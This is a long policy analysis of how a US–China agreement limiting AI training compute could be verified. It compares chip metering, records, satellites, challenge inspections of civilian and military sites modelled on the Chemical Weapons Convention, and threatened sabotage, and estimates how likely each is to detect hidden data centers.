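The theory's implications for AI depend on the size of the site. A very large data center is like a battleship because it takes a long time to build and is hard to hide. The two countries might therefore watch such sites without visiting them. A site with 800 chips is more like an aircraft factory that also makes civilian planes. Detecting it would require much more access and inspections of many places that had nothing to do with AI.

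Coe and Vaynman also expect the trade-off to be more severe for secretive governments and for military-owned sites. A free press and private ownership already make more of a country's information public. By that reasoning, the same number of inspections would harm China more than the United States, which could help explain a Chinese refusal even if China had no covert program. But China's secrecy would also give Americans more reason to insist on inspections, because they would know less about China without them.

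### A data center inside a base

Suppose China had 10,000 H100-equivalents in a building on an air base, and the United States wanted to inspect it. Inspectors could learn the building's exact location, how it got its power, and what the chips were doing, all of which would help an attacker. A Chinese inspection of an American base would raise the same problem.

If American satellites had prompted the request, the United States would already know the location of a building above ground. A visit would reveal much more about an underground site, including its depth, the thickness of its doors and the routes in. Inspectors would also have to cross the base, where they might see aircraft, air defenses or how the guards worked.

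Details of the power supply would be more useful to an attacker. The site would need about 14 megawatts, probably from a few large transformers that could take months or years to replace. Someone who knew where the transformers were, and how long the backup generators could run, could stop the computing without hitting the building. If the rest of the base used the same supply, an attack might also cut power to its radar and communications.

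The most sensitive fact about the chips would usually be their use, which might be analyzing satellite photographs or selecting targets. An enemy who knew which units depended on the chips could time an attack to do the most damage, and one who knew which model the chips ran could look for ways to deceive it. Harack and colleagues expect especially high political barriers to detailed rules on AI in weapons and other mobile military devices.

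How much of this the inspectors need depends on what the agreement limits. If it limits undeclared chips, they only have to enter the building and count the chips, without learning what the chips are doing or how the base gets its electricity. If it limits training, they need some evidence of the workload, such as power readings taken close to the chips. If it also limits the use of AI for AI research, they have to find out what the inference is for, which an army would least want to reveal. A rule about chips could therefore pass Coe and Vaynman's test at a base where a rule about automated research would fail.

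An army could find continuous metering harder to accept than a single visit, because a meter that takes two readings a second would show every rise in activity for years, including one just before a military operation. Moving the meter's readout inside the base would reduce this risk, but the other country would then have to trust whoever reported the results. An army might prefer a few short visits a year to a permanent meter, even though metering is normally the less intrusive option at commercial data centers.

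Penalties for cheating can make the trade-off worse. The MIRI draft's threat of a last-resort attack on a violator's facility may deter cheating, but it also makes the coordinates and power connections of every inspected site more dangerous to share. China might refuse an inspection because it was hiding a violation, or because it feared the United States would wrongly accuse it and use what inspectors had seen to plan a strike.

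## How a military site could be inspected without exposing its secrets

If an agreement limits only the number of undeclared AI chips, inspectors on a base just need to determine whether the site holds more than that number.

Managed access would limit the visit to that question. *The United Kingdom Norway Initiative further research*, a paper from a joint project on checking the dismantlement of nuclear warheads, assigns most of the work of arranging managed access to the host. The host has to protect the facility's sensitive information before letting anyone in.

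The most detailed rules for inspecting a suspected site are in the Chemical Weapons Convention's Verification Annex, under *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*. No inspector has used them in a real challenge inspection, but at least eight countries, including the United States, had rehearsed them by 2002, according to the record of an expert workshop, *The Conduct of Challenge Inspections Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Tucker 2002).

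### The chemical weapons procedure

Most of the time limits run from the inspectors' arrival at an agreed point of entry, usually an airport:

| Time limit | Step |
|---|---|
| At least 12 hours before arrival | The host learns which site the inspectors want to see |
| Within 12 hours after arrival | The host starts recording vehicles that leave the site |
| Within 24 hours | The host accepts the requested perimeter or proposes another |
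| Within 36 hours | The inspectors reach the perimeter and take over the watch on the exits |
| Within 108 hours | The inspectors go inside |
| Up to 84 hours in all | The inspection itself, unless the host agrees to extend it |

The accuser's request must describe the concern, the information behind it and the location, if possible with map coordinates to the nearest second (about 30 meters). The head of the OPCW then picks a team that includes no citizens of the accusing or accused country. The accuser may send an observer. The accused country can refuse the observer, but the final report must record the refusal.

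Once the team lands, the two sides settle the perimeter of the area to be inspected. It must run at least ten meters outside any building and may not cut through a security fence. The host can propose an alternative to the requested perimeter, as long as it encloses the whole of the original area. If the two sides still disagree 72 hours after the team reaches the site, the host's proposal becomes the final perimeter.

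The inspectors watch the exits from a strip up to 50 meters wide outside the perimeter. They can film departing traffic and look inside trucks, though the host may restrict their view of sensitive cargo. They may not search people, departing private cars, or anything entering the site.

Before the inspectors enter, the host gives them a scale map and a briefing, in which it can point out equipment and areas it considers sensitive. The two sides then negotiate access to each place. The host may remove papers, log off computers, cover equipment with shrouds, or let only one inspector into certain areas. It may also limit the team to a number or percentage of the buildings, or of the rooms inside a sensitive building, but the inspectors choose which ones.

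A host may keep inspectors out of a room to protect national security, but not to hide a violation. It still has to make every reasonable effort to show that nothing forbidden is inside, for example by lifting part of a shroud or letting inspectors look in from the doorway. The inspectors assess in their final report how much access the host gave, so other governments can judge whether it cooperated.

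Britain tested the procedure at its own government facilities and concluded that a host can provide some form of access to any building, however sensitive, according to a Foreign Office expert at the workshop Tucker recorded. This is encouraging, although a rehearsal is much less threatening than an inspection requested by a rival.

### Why chips need an earlier watch on the gates

This timetable would be too slow for AI chips. Up to 48 hours can pass between the notice and the inspectors' arrival at the perimeter. Nobody has to record what leaves during the first 24 hours, which is long enough to remove 10,000 H100s. The host's own records for the second day would be little help, since the OPCW considers such self-monitoring "utterly lacking in credibility", according to Tucker.

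A host can use up most of the available time without breaking a rule. In the workshop's fictional inspection of a chemical complex, the host kept a four-person advance team waiting near the airport until the other 26 inspectors and their equipment had arrived. The team reached the site 33 hours after the first arrivals landed and went inside at hour 108.

The exemption for private cars would also be a serious gap. At a trial inspection of a chemical plant, dozens of vehicles left during a shift change, and the inspectors could concentrate only on the large trucks. Chips, unlike tanks of chemicals, fit in a car. If technicians took the chips out of their servers and put 50 in each car, 200 cars could carry away all 10,000, and many large bases have more than 200 commuters.

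But the host needs some time to cover equipment and put papers away before the inspectors enter. The US Defense Department regards the full 108 hours as an absolute right, though others dispute this. An AI agreement could satisfy both sides by setting one deadline for reaching the site and a later one for entering the building. Inspectors would be at the gates within a few hours, with a right to check every vehicle, and the host could then take several days to prepare the building. Article X of the MIRI draft comes close to this, since it provides for searches at the exits, but it allows only 24 hours before entry. Inspectors who already worked at declared data centers in the country could reach many bases faster than a team flying in.

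Asking for an explanation first would cause a similar delay. The Chemical Weapons Convention's *Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding* encourages members to consult before requesting an inspection and gives the accused country ten days to reply. Scher and colleagues' draft shortens this to five days. The workshop's experts thought many countries would be insulted by a request made without private consultation, but they also recognized that asking first could prompt a violator to remove the evidence. The accuser could avoid this by asking for an explanation and sending inspectors to the site's gates at the same time.

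### Four checks on a suspected base

The Chemical Weapons Convention requires inspectors to begin with the least intrusive procedure they consider acceptable and to use more intrusive ones only if necessary. Suppose an AI agreement let an undeclared site hold up to 1,000 H100-equivalents, and the United States suspected that a building on a Chinese base held 10,000.

The agreement would first have to define an AI chip. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests using the definition in US export controls, which would exclude most ordinary processors and most graphics chips made for personal computers. An army could then run a center of any size on ordinary processors, for weather forecasts or logistics, and include up to 1,000 AI chips. These permitted centers would be the easiest for inspectors to mistake for a violation.

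The least intrusive check is to estimate the building's power and cooling capacity from outside. At roughly 1.4 kilowatts per H100, including servers and cooling, a building that can draw only half a megawatt can run about 360 of them. Newer chips that do twice as much computing per watt would still leave it below the limit. Inspectors could then clear the building without entering it, if they had found all its power lines and the host had no chips in storage. A high capacity would be inconclusive, because a permitted center drawing five megawatts might have the same transformers and cooling units as a forbidden one. The host would also have to reveal something about the base's electricity supply, which it may want to keep from an attacker. It could reduce this risk by showing inspectors only the lines into the suspected building.

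Vehicle checks at the gate are somewhat more intrusive. They can show that no large load of servers left after the checks began, but not what is in the building or what left earlier. Inspectors would also learn how busy the base is and what kinds of cargo it handles. Whenever a permitted center replaced old equipment, inspectors could mistake ordinary servers for AI servers, since the crates look much alike. The host would have to open some crates, or weigh them to show they were too light to hold AI servers. Although vehicle checks are the second least intrusive of the four checks, they have to start first, because otherwise the host could remove servers before the other three began.

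On a brief escorted walk, an inspector could tell a data hall from a workshop or a hangar and count the racks, the tall cabinets that hold servers. At four eight-chip servers per rack, 1,000 H100s fill about 31 racks and 10,000 fill more than 300. A hall with five such racks would be within the limit, but one of Nvidia's newer GB200 racks holds 72 chips with the computing capacity of about 150 H100s, so seven of those would exceed the limit. The walk would reveal the route in, the building's layout and the size of the computing center. The host could screen off the route and shroud the racks, but the inspector then couldn't tell a rack of AI chips from a rack of ordinary processors.

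Inspectors could check the host's declaration by counting chips in the rooms they can enter. They would choose racks at random and stand beside the host's technicians as they opened them, to avoid the kind of dispute that followed the sampling at Parchin. Suppose a permitted center has 400 racks and the host says that none contains AI chips. If the host had hidden just over 1,000 H100s in 32 of the racks, opening 35 would give inspectors a 95 percent chance of finding at least one of those 32. If it had put newer chips in only seven racks, inspectors would have to open about 140 for the same chance.

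Counting the chips would reveal their type and perhaps their supplier, which could embarrass a country that had obtained them despite export controls. The host could cover everything in the rack except the chips, and cryptographic methods might hide the serial numbers from the inspectors.

The count might also be unnecessary if armies kept AI chips out of their other computing centers, because finding even one there would prove that the host had lied. Scher and colleagues ask governments to avoid mixing AI chips with other hardware at declared facilities where they can, and cite a START I treaty rule that kept long-range missiles away from space-launch sites. They don't consider the separation essential, and an army might find it inconvenient.

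Inspectors looking for nuclear weapons can measure radiation, but AI chips have no comparable signature. The *Menzingen Verification Experiment Report* (2023), from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), describes a field test of inspections to confirm that storage sites linked to military bases held no nuclear weapons. The procedures included radiation measurements to show that an object was not nuclear. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* notes that AI chips lack distinctive physical features and are hard to tell from other computers at a distance, so at some point the host has to uncover the equipment.

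### What a refusal would mean

Whether a refusal justifies the presumption of guilt that Baker and colleagues mention depends on how often innocent hosts would refuse the same request.

This example uses invented numbers. Suppose American analysts think there is a 10 percent chance that a base hides a forbidden data center, and they ask for full entry. Suppose also that 95 percent of guilty bases would refuse, and that 80 percent of innocent ones would refuse to protect other secrets. Out of 1,000 such bases, 95 of the 100 guilty ones and 720 of the 900 innocent ones would refuse. Only 95 of the 815 refusals would come from guilty bases, so a refusal raises the analysts' estimate from 10 percent to about 12 percent.

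Now suppose the analysts ask for a milder check, such as an escorted walk past shrouded equipment, which only 20 percent of innocent bases would refuse but 90 percent of guilty ones would. There would be 90 guilty refusals and 180 innocent ones, and a refusal would raise the suspicion to about 33 percent. In general:

odds of guilt after a refusal = odds before × (share of guilty sites that refuse ÷ share of innocent sites that refuse)

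Refusing full entry multiplies the odds by only 1.2, while refusing the milder request multiplies them by 4.5, so the accuser learns more from a refusal when it has asked for less. Acceptance is also informative. On the same numbers, a host that accepts the milder check lowers the suspicion to about 1.4 percent before the inspectors have seen anything.

Even if the host refused the milder check, presuming guilt would be wrong two times in three. The accuser could then propose a different check. If the host refused that one too, and the two refusals were independent, the probability of guilt would rise to about 69 percent. But they would not be fully independent, because a general who rejects one foreign visit on principle will probably reject the next.

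The milder check also has to be hard for a guilty host to pass. A host that has moved its chips to another building can welcome inspectors to the first one. If only 30 percent of guilty hosts refused, a refusal would raise the probability of guilt to just 14 percent, and acceptance would lower it only to about 9 percent.

Nobody knows how often hosts would refuse inspections. The two governments could learn something about how innocent hosts behave from practice visits to bases that neither side suspects, and those visits might also make innocent hosts less likely to refuse. The governments would still have to guess how guilty hosts would behave. Wasil and colleagues think a promising model for data centers is a limited number of highly structured inspections that only count specific hardware. This model would probably also reduce refusals, since a commander who knows exactly what inspectors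 will ask for has less reason to turn them away.

### Hidden rooms

Inspectors with narrow access may miss the chips. In the workshop's fictional inspection, the host let the team into only five of the 15 rooms in a research building, selected at random by room number. On the way out, the team leader noticed what looked like a high-security area and asked to see it. The host refused because those rooms were not among the five selected.

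If the forbidden equipment is all in one room, inspectors who pick five of 15 rooms at random have a one-in-three chance of finding it. Random choice works well for chips spread across many racks, but seven of the newest racks could fit in a single room. Inspectors would do better to choose the rooms themselves, as the convention's wording suggests, by following the thickest power cables and cooling pipes. This would reveal more about the base's electricity supply, so the host might agree to show them the room if the cables stay hidden.

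The IAEA guards against hidden rooms by checking a facility's design, partly through visits during construction. Baker and colleagues suggest doing the same for AI data centers. This makes sense for declared sites, but an army is unlikely to let foreign inspectors visit a bunker while it is being built. At an existing building, inspectors could compare the outside measurements with the rooms they had seen, but this would not reveal a hidden basement.

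The host might also enlarge the perimeter. The workshop's experts warned that this would give it more places to hide things taken from the suspected building. On an air base, those places would include every hangar and storeroom. Inspectors who found no violation should therefore report only that the rooms they entered held no more than 1,000 H100-equivalents, not that the whole base did.

### What the accuser gives away, and what it gains

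The workshop's experts thought a government could leave its intelligence sources out of an inspection request and cite press reports and other public information where possible. But the inspectors would need precise details to use their time well. If they walked straight to the basement of one building among hundreds, Chinese counterintelligence officers would ask who had worked there.

Shrouds can hide what a computer is for, but a successful inspection still confirms to the United States that its analysts had identified the right building, which would be valuable to anyone choosing targets. Using inspectors from other countries would help only a little, because the United States would still have to learn the result.

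Under the MIRI draft, inspectors may report only relevant findings. This gives the host limited protection, because the treaty's technical body must give Washington and Beijing everything it receives or generates, including inspection results, without filtering. If an inspector photographed an unrelated radar and filed the picture, the other government would receive it. It would be safer to decide before the visit what the inspectors may record, and to let the host check their notes and cameras before they leave.

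The accuser could protect its informant by asking to see several buildings when it suspected only one. If it named five, the host would find it harder to work out what the informant had said, but would have to open four more buildings to people it did not trust.

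## Packages that combine the two approaches, compared

Governments could combine meters, records, satellites and visits in many ways. The five packages compared here range from no access at all to the widest access anyone has proposed:

- Threatened sabotage: there is no agreement. Each country watches the other with its own spies and satellites, and threatens to wreck any AI project it considers too dangerous.
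- Metering only: each country declares its large data centers and accepts meters in them.
- Metering plus records: the two countries also promise not to interfere with each other's satellites, share power and chip records, and have a duty to explain anomalies.
- Civilian visits: each country can also make 20 short-notice visits a year to civilian sites it suspects. At military sites, inspectors can only make checks from outside.
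- Inspections anywhere: the visits can also take inspectors inside military bases.

Most of these parts appear in published plans. *How to Catch a GPU* compares eight proposals, of which seven include a registry of chip locations, six challenge inspections and five power monitoring. The two that leave out challenge inspections, *A Narrow Path* and *Keep the Future Human*, also have the highest training threshold, 10^27 FLOP. With so few proposals this may be a coincidence, but the pattern makes sense because only a very large hidden site could exceed that threshold within a year.

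### How threatened sabotage would work

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, argue that the United States and China already deter each other in roughly this way, which they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Dan Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang then headed the data company Scale AI. In their account, if one country tried to gain dominance through AI, its rival would disrupt the project. The rival might start with covert operations to degrade training runs, and in the extreme case it would bomb the data centers. Neither country makes the attempt because each expects this response.

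*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) also says mutual threats could be the default. It adds two methods to the list, tampering with a rival's models and attacking its chip supply, and suggests that the threat alone might lead countries to police themselves.

This approach is attractive because no country has to sign a treaty or admit an inspector. Hendrycks and colleagues think a treaty without verification would be ineffective, because each side would fear that the other was working in secret and would continue its own secret work. They also expect countries to break any treaty not backed by the threat of force.

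But a government can't sabotage a site it hasn't found, so the threat works best against huge, visible data centers, which are also the easiest to cover in an agreement. The threat also depends on intelligence that may be wrong. If a government attacked five sites and was 80 percent sure of each, there would be a 67 percent chance that at least one was innocent.

The precedents are not very reassuring either. Scher and colleagues cite Stuxnet, the computer worm reportedly built by the United States and Israel that destroyed many of Iran's uranium centrifuges around 2010. They also cite the Israeli and American air strikes on Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. But Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. Hendrycks and colleagues mention a closer precedent: in the early 1960s, the United States considered crippling China's nuclear program. It never did, and China tested its first bomb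 in October 1964. If Washington held back then, its threat to bomb a Chinese data center now is hard to believe, though a deniable cyberattack is more plausible.

Hendrycks and colleagues accept that deterrence would need to be maintained. They recommend that governments spell out how they would escalate, build data centers far from cities, and give each other some transparency into those data centers. This transparency is already a step toward metering.

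Governments could also combine threats with an agreement. Article XII of the MIRI draft, which permits attacks as a last resort, requires the attacker to publish a statement naming its targets and the conditions under which it would stop. The other members agree not to retaliate against a justified attack or treat it as an act of aggression. Neither government seems likely to keep that promise after a missile hits one of its data centers.

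### Four violations

This comparison uses a training threshold of 10^26 FLOP and chips running at 40 percent of peak speed. There are four ways to cheat. The first is a forbidden training run at a declared site. The second is an undeclared civilian site with 100,000 H100s, which could finish such a run in 29 days. The third is a site with 5,000 H100s inside a military base, which would need 1.6 years. The fourth is a network of 100 small civilian sites with 1,000 H100s each, which would take about 38 days if splitting the run across sites required 30 percent more computing.

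The table gives a rough judgment of how likely the other country would be to discover each violation in time and prove it:

| Package | Run at a declared site | 100,000-chip civilian site | 5,000-chip site in a base | 100 linked small sites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threatened sabotage | Poor | Easy to find, hard to prove | Poor | Poor |
| Metering only | Good, if the meters work | Easy to find, hard to prove | Poor | Poor |
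| Metering plus records | Good, if the meters work | Easy to find, slow to prove | Poor | Fair |
| Civilian visits | Good, if the meters work | Good | Poor | Fair, better with a tip |
| Inspections anywhere | Good, if the meters work | Good | Fair, with a tip | Fair, better with a tip |

Threatened sabotage involves no agreement and therefore no declared sites, so its first entry concerns a data center that everyone knows about. A satellite can show that the data center is running, but not whether it is training a model or answering customers. To find out, the other government would need an informant or a way into the company's network. Meters are much better at distinguishing these two uses, and a right to visit other buildings adds nothing to that.

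The 100,000-chip site would draw about 140 megawatts, so all five packages should find it. There should also be time to act before the run finishes, since even xAI, which built its Colossus data center unusually fast, took 122 days to get its first 100,000 chips running. The packages differ in how the dispute would go after that. With metering only, the accused government could call the building an ordinary cloud data center it had forgotten to list and say nothing more. A duty to explain would make silence a violation. The MIRI draft gives a government 36 hours to acknowledge a concern and five days to clarify it.

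A false explanation can still delay a resolution for years. The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty was roughly equivalent to metering plus records, without the meters. The United States and the Soviet Union promised not to interfere with each other's satellites and set up a commission to handle complaints, but neither could inspect the other's sites. In 1983, American satellites detected a large radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, where the treaty did not allow one. Moscow said it was for tracking objects in space. It let a group of American congressmen visit the site in 1987 but did not admit the violation until October 1989. Six years would be too long to resolve a question about a 29-day training run under an AI agreement. The main reason to prefer a right to visit civilian sites over records alone is that a visit could settle the question within days.

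The package that allows inspections anywhere has a clear advantage only on military bases. If a base can draw 20 megawatts, checking from outside would reveal little about whether it houses AI chips, because radars, workshops and ordinary computers could use all of that power. An inspector inside could recognize the chips, but only after someone had worked out which base and which building to visit.

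The 100 small sites are easier to detect than they look. Each resembles a hospital or a supermarket from above, but together they hold 100,000 chips. That leaves a gap in the sales records 20 times larger than the 5,000 missing chips in the base, which makes it easier to notice. A hundred sites also need far more staff, any of whom might reveal them.

None of the packages would cover chips outside the US and China, a serious gap because companies from both countries use large amounts of computing abroad. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, reports a White House claim that Moonshot AI trained its Kimi K3 model on Nvidia chips accessed through cloud services in Thailand. A Thai data center would appear on neither country's list. On November 16, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those Chinese entities can rent overseas,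 according to AsiaOne. An agreement could require each government to declare what its companies rent abroad, but the host country would have to consent to the meters.

### What 20 visits a year could find

Suppose China had one hidden data center among 400 civilian sites that looked equally suspicious to the United States, and did not move the chips. Inspecting 20 different sites a year would give the United States a 5 percent chance of finding it that year. If intelligence had narrowed the list to 40 sites that included the right one, the chance would be 50 percent. Doubling the number of visits without better intelligence would raise the chance only from 5 to 10 percent, so the United States should care more about the quality of its list than about the number of visits. If the shorter list had only a 60 percent chance of including the right site, the chance of finding it would fall from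 50 to 30 percent.

An operator might move the chips out of the building between the notice and the inspectors' arrival. If that worked half the time, the 50 percent chance of detection would fall to 25 percent.

The operator could also move the chips into a building that inspectors had already visited. With fixed chips, a visit crosses a site off the list for good, and two years of visits would cover all 40. If the chips could be in any of the 40 buildings at each visit, every visit would have a 1-in-40 chance, however many had come before:

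chance of finding them in a year = 1 − (39/40)^20 = 40 percent

After two years it would be 64 percent instead of 100. Inspectors could prevent some of this by sealing the main power switch of each empty building or putting a camera in front of it. They would then need to return only if someone broke the seal.

Moving is also expensive for the cheater, and it interrupts training. Ten thousand H100s need a second building with 14 megawatts of power and cooling ready, and that building could also be spotted by satellite. If each of the 20 visits prompted a move that stopped training for a week, the program would lose 38 percent of the year. A careful operator would probably move only when a visit came close, and so would lose less time.

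The worst place the chips could go is a military base. Under the package with civilian visits, inspectors one day behind the trucks could follow them to the gate but no further. They could record that the trucks had gone in, which would be strong grounds for suspicion but not proof, and the host would have to explain it.

A network of small sites is hard to find because many other buildings look like them. By the same arithmetic, if all 100 sites were on the list of 400, 20 random visits would have a 99.7 percent chance of reaching at least one. But a site with 1,000 chips looks so ordinary that the list might contain 40,000 buildings, which would bring the chance back to about 5 percent. A single tip about one of the sites would help far more than a larger quota of visits.

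### What each government would object to

Neither government has commented on these packages, so its likely objections have to come from what it has said and done elsewhere.

Threats of sabotage would worry both countries. China could say that the threats are unequal, because the United States has about ten times as much AI computing, by the Institute for Progress's estimate, and could lose several data centers and still be ahead. Americans could say that their data centers are easier targets, since companies announce them and local newspapers cover the construction. The best reply to both is that each country can plan sabotage whether or not the other approves, and that clear warnings at least make a mistaken attack less likely.

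If a deal included only metering, Americans would object that the Chinese program that matters would be at a site without meters. Supporters can answer that American spies would keep looking for that program, as they do now, and that the meters would make it harder to supply with chips. The Institute for Progress agrees that each side needs high confidence that the other has no large unreported data centers. It expects intelligence agencies to play a large role if the two countries make a deal before the verification technology is ready.

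President Trump might also object that he opposes global rules on AI, but a two-country agreement he had negotiated himself would be easier to defend than a global regulator. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent raised a different objection on September 8: "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause" (quoted in the Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier*, 2026). His objection is an argument for verification, since without it nobody in Washington could tell whether China had paused.

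China's most practical objection to declaring its chips is that the list would show which ones it had obtained despite American export controls. The United States could offer an amnesty for any chips China declared by an agreed date, while keeping its controls on future sales. Many in Congress would hate this, but if the United States used the declarations to hunt for smugglers, China would have a reason to leave smuggled chips off the list.

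Beijing may also insist that the rules apply to American companies first. China Central Television, the state broadcaster, set out that condition in a post before the September talks and also asked both sides to distinguish a "genuine security threat" from competition in technology. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, thinks the first condition is closer to being met than it sounds, because Washington has already restricted the release of some American models. A better reply to Beijing would be to install the first meters in both countries on the same day.

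China's generals might fear that the United States would use a promise not to hide things from satellites, like the one in the MIRI draft, to complain about tunnels and camouflage unrelated to AI. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty banned deliberate concealment but did not require either side to change its current construction practices. To ease that fear, an AI agreement could include the same exception and limit the promise to data centers.

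China could forge its records, as the American side objects, but it would have to keep its power, sales and shipping records consistent with each other for years, and foreign suppliers hold copies of some of them. These obstacles are weaker for chips that China makes itself.

China would have reason to fear that Americans would use civilian visits to look around its technology companies. The best reply is that inspectors would only count chips, that China could make the same visits in the United States, and that Chinese factories have hosted hundreds of chemical inspections.

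Civilian visits are a problem for the United States partly because the Fourth Amendment protects companies as well as people from unreasonable searches. The 1998 law that implemented the Chemical Weapons Convention provides for search warrants when an owner refuses entry. But a court might not issue a warrant to a Chinese inspector who declined to say why a warehouse in Ohio looked suspicious. Congress could make consent to inspection a condition of buying AI chips in bulk. That would cover most large owners, but not the owner of a building that contains no chips.

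American critics would also say that closed bases give China an obvious place to hide chips. Supporters can reply that a base with 100,000 chips would be very hard to miss from outside, but they have no equally good answer for a base with 5,000.

Both governments would object that inspectors allowed to go anywhere would learn military secrets. Managed access is the best reply, and it might persuade some officials if inspectors were only counting chips. But neither government has ever let the other choose which of its bases to enter.

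### What could start now

Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, according to AsiaOne. They are not expected to agree on inspections there, but several parts of the middle packages don't need a treaty.

The gradual route in the MIRI draft begins with diplomacy as well as chip declarations. The two leaders would issue a joint declaration on responsible AI and promise not to be the first to use AI in cyberattacks on power grids, hospitals and other critical infrastructure. Before negotiating any limits, the two countries would then set up secure channels between senior officials and give advance notice of large training runs.

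The two governments have so far chosen the easiest items on this list. Their understanding about humans in military decisions resembles the opening declaration, and the incident channel belongs to the next stage. They have not yet adopted the chip declarations, which any later verification would need.

Most 2026 proposals for the dialogue are also modest. In July, the Carnegie Endowment suggested that officials share emerging threats and ways of testing models for dangerous abilities, and leave less sensitive subjects to nongovernmental experts. The Center for American Progress wanted an emergency line, an agreed definition of a genuine security threat, and a regular working group on pacing. It also wanted both countries to publish their research on keeping AI under control. The Institute for Progress came closest to verification, proposing that the two sides discuss which tools they would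 use and whether to check each other directly or hire a third party.

US–China talks on AI could fail over much smaller matters than inspections. The Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* warned in July that competition over chips and military uses leaves any discussion of AI safety vulnerable to disputes over intent, access and verification.

Engineers can test verification methods before diplomats reach an agreement. Amodo, a hardware engineering firm, describes two pilot projects in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*. Amodo is fitting network taps to a rack of Nvidia H200s so that it can rerun declared work. Lucid Computing, a startup, operates a test site where a government-funded team tries to defeat the monitoring. The team controls the test plan and publishes its results, including the failures.

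The Institute for Progress wants to turn this kind of test into a competition. Each team would get a small cluster, sign mock agreements with the others, and could win prizes for cheating undetected or for proving that a rival had cheated. The institute notes that, by some counts, barely 50 people in the world work on technical AI verification. If Chinese teams took part, each country could try to break the other's meters before trusting them. The results would be a much better basis for a deal than a laboratory's own report that its meter works.

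The two governments could also promise now not to interfere with each other's satellites. Scher and colleagues put this promise in the final agreement, but it could come much earlier, since Washington and Moscow made the same one in 1972, long before either accepted inspectors. Exchanging lists of the largest data centers would give away little, because satellites and local newspapers have already revealed many of them. The exchange would also give both sides practice in reporting sites and correcting mistakes.

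### What could trigger wider access

An agreement could begin with metering and records, and specify in advance what would trigger visits. If adding visits required a new vote, the country under suspicion would vote no. The triggers should therefore be facts that both countries can measure.

A gap in the chip records is the obvious trigger for extra visits, but it wouldn't work at the start of an agreement. The high and low estimates of the number of chips smuggled into China differ by 900,000 H100s, enough for 180 hidden sites with 5,000 chips each, so China's first declaration would look incomplete even if it were accurate. New chips are easier to track. If factory records showed 50,000 chips leaving in one quarter and the next register listed only 45,000 of them, China would have to account for the other 5,000 by a deadline, or the United States would gain extra visits.

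A failure to answer could also be the trigger, with each anomaly that a government left unexplained after five days giving the other country one more visit. This would reward prompt explanations, but the two sides would need a rule for what counts as an explanation, because a government could otherwise send a long reply that explained nothing.

Access should probably also widen on a schedule, even without a violation, because better algorithms keep making small hidden sites more useful. The MIRI draft provides for a review conference every three years. If algorithms improved threefold a year, a developer would by then need only 1/27 of the original computing power for the same result. Scher and colleagues concede that the interval may need to be shorter. If a yearly review automatically lowered the minimum size of site open to visits unless both governments agreed otherwise, a government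 that wanted to keep the existing minimum would have to persuade the other.

Scheduled steps also have a political advantage, because neither country has to accuse the other. China could accept civilian visits in the second year because the agreement said so, and the United States would not have to reveal an informant to get them. However, a government might quit just before a step it disliked. Under the MIRI draft, a country that leaves must give 12 months' notice and remove or disable its large chip clusters, but it is hard to see who would make the United States or China do that.

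### Where the two governments cannot both get their way

Some of the conflicts have a workable compromise. With an automatic quota of inspections, neither country has to justify a visit, so they avoid the old argument over whether a request may rest on one country's own intelligence. The conflict over smuggled chips can also be resolved if Washington prefers an accurate list of chips to more prosecutions.

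The conflict over military bases is different because no wording can satisfy both governments. Suppose the United States demands assurance that no Chinese base contains 5,000 AI chips, and China refuses to let Americans inspect bases of their choosing. Satellites can't provide that assurance, nor can checking the power supply of a base that draws 20 megawatts for other reasons. A permanent meter might, but China would have at least as much reason to refuse that as an inspection. Chip records could eventually help with new chips, but not with a stockpile that existed before the agreement. Either one government has to give way, or both have to agree on a limit for which 5,000 hidden chips don't matter.

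The risk of leaving bases closed to inspectors depends on the training threshold. At 10^27 FLOP, the hidden site would take so long to finish a training run that the United States could reasonably drop its demand for access for a while. At 10^26, the run would take 1.6 years, and Americans would disagree about whether that was slow enough to tolerate. At 10^25, it would take only about two months, and the United States would have to rely on China's word about what happens on the bases, where it trusts China least.

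The United States faces the same limit. An American negotiator who demanded access to Chinese bases would have to offer access to American ones, and Washington might back down before Beijing did.

War on the Rocks suggests that limits on AI start with the computing used for training, because data centers and their power sources are visible and an agreement could compel the centers to produce logs. The 1963 test ban also began with what governments could check. It ended American and Soviet tests in the atmosphere, but both countries went on testing underground for more than 25 years.
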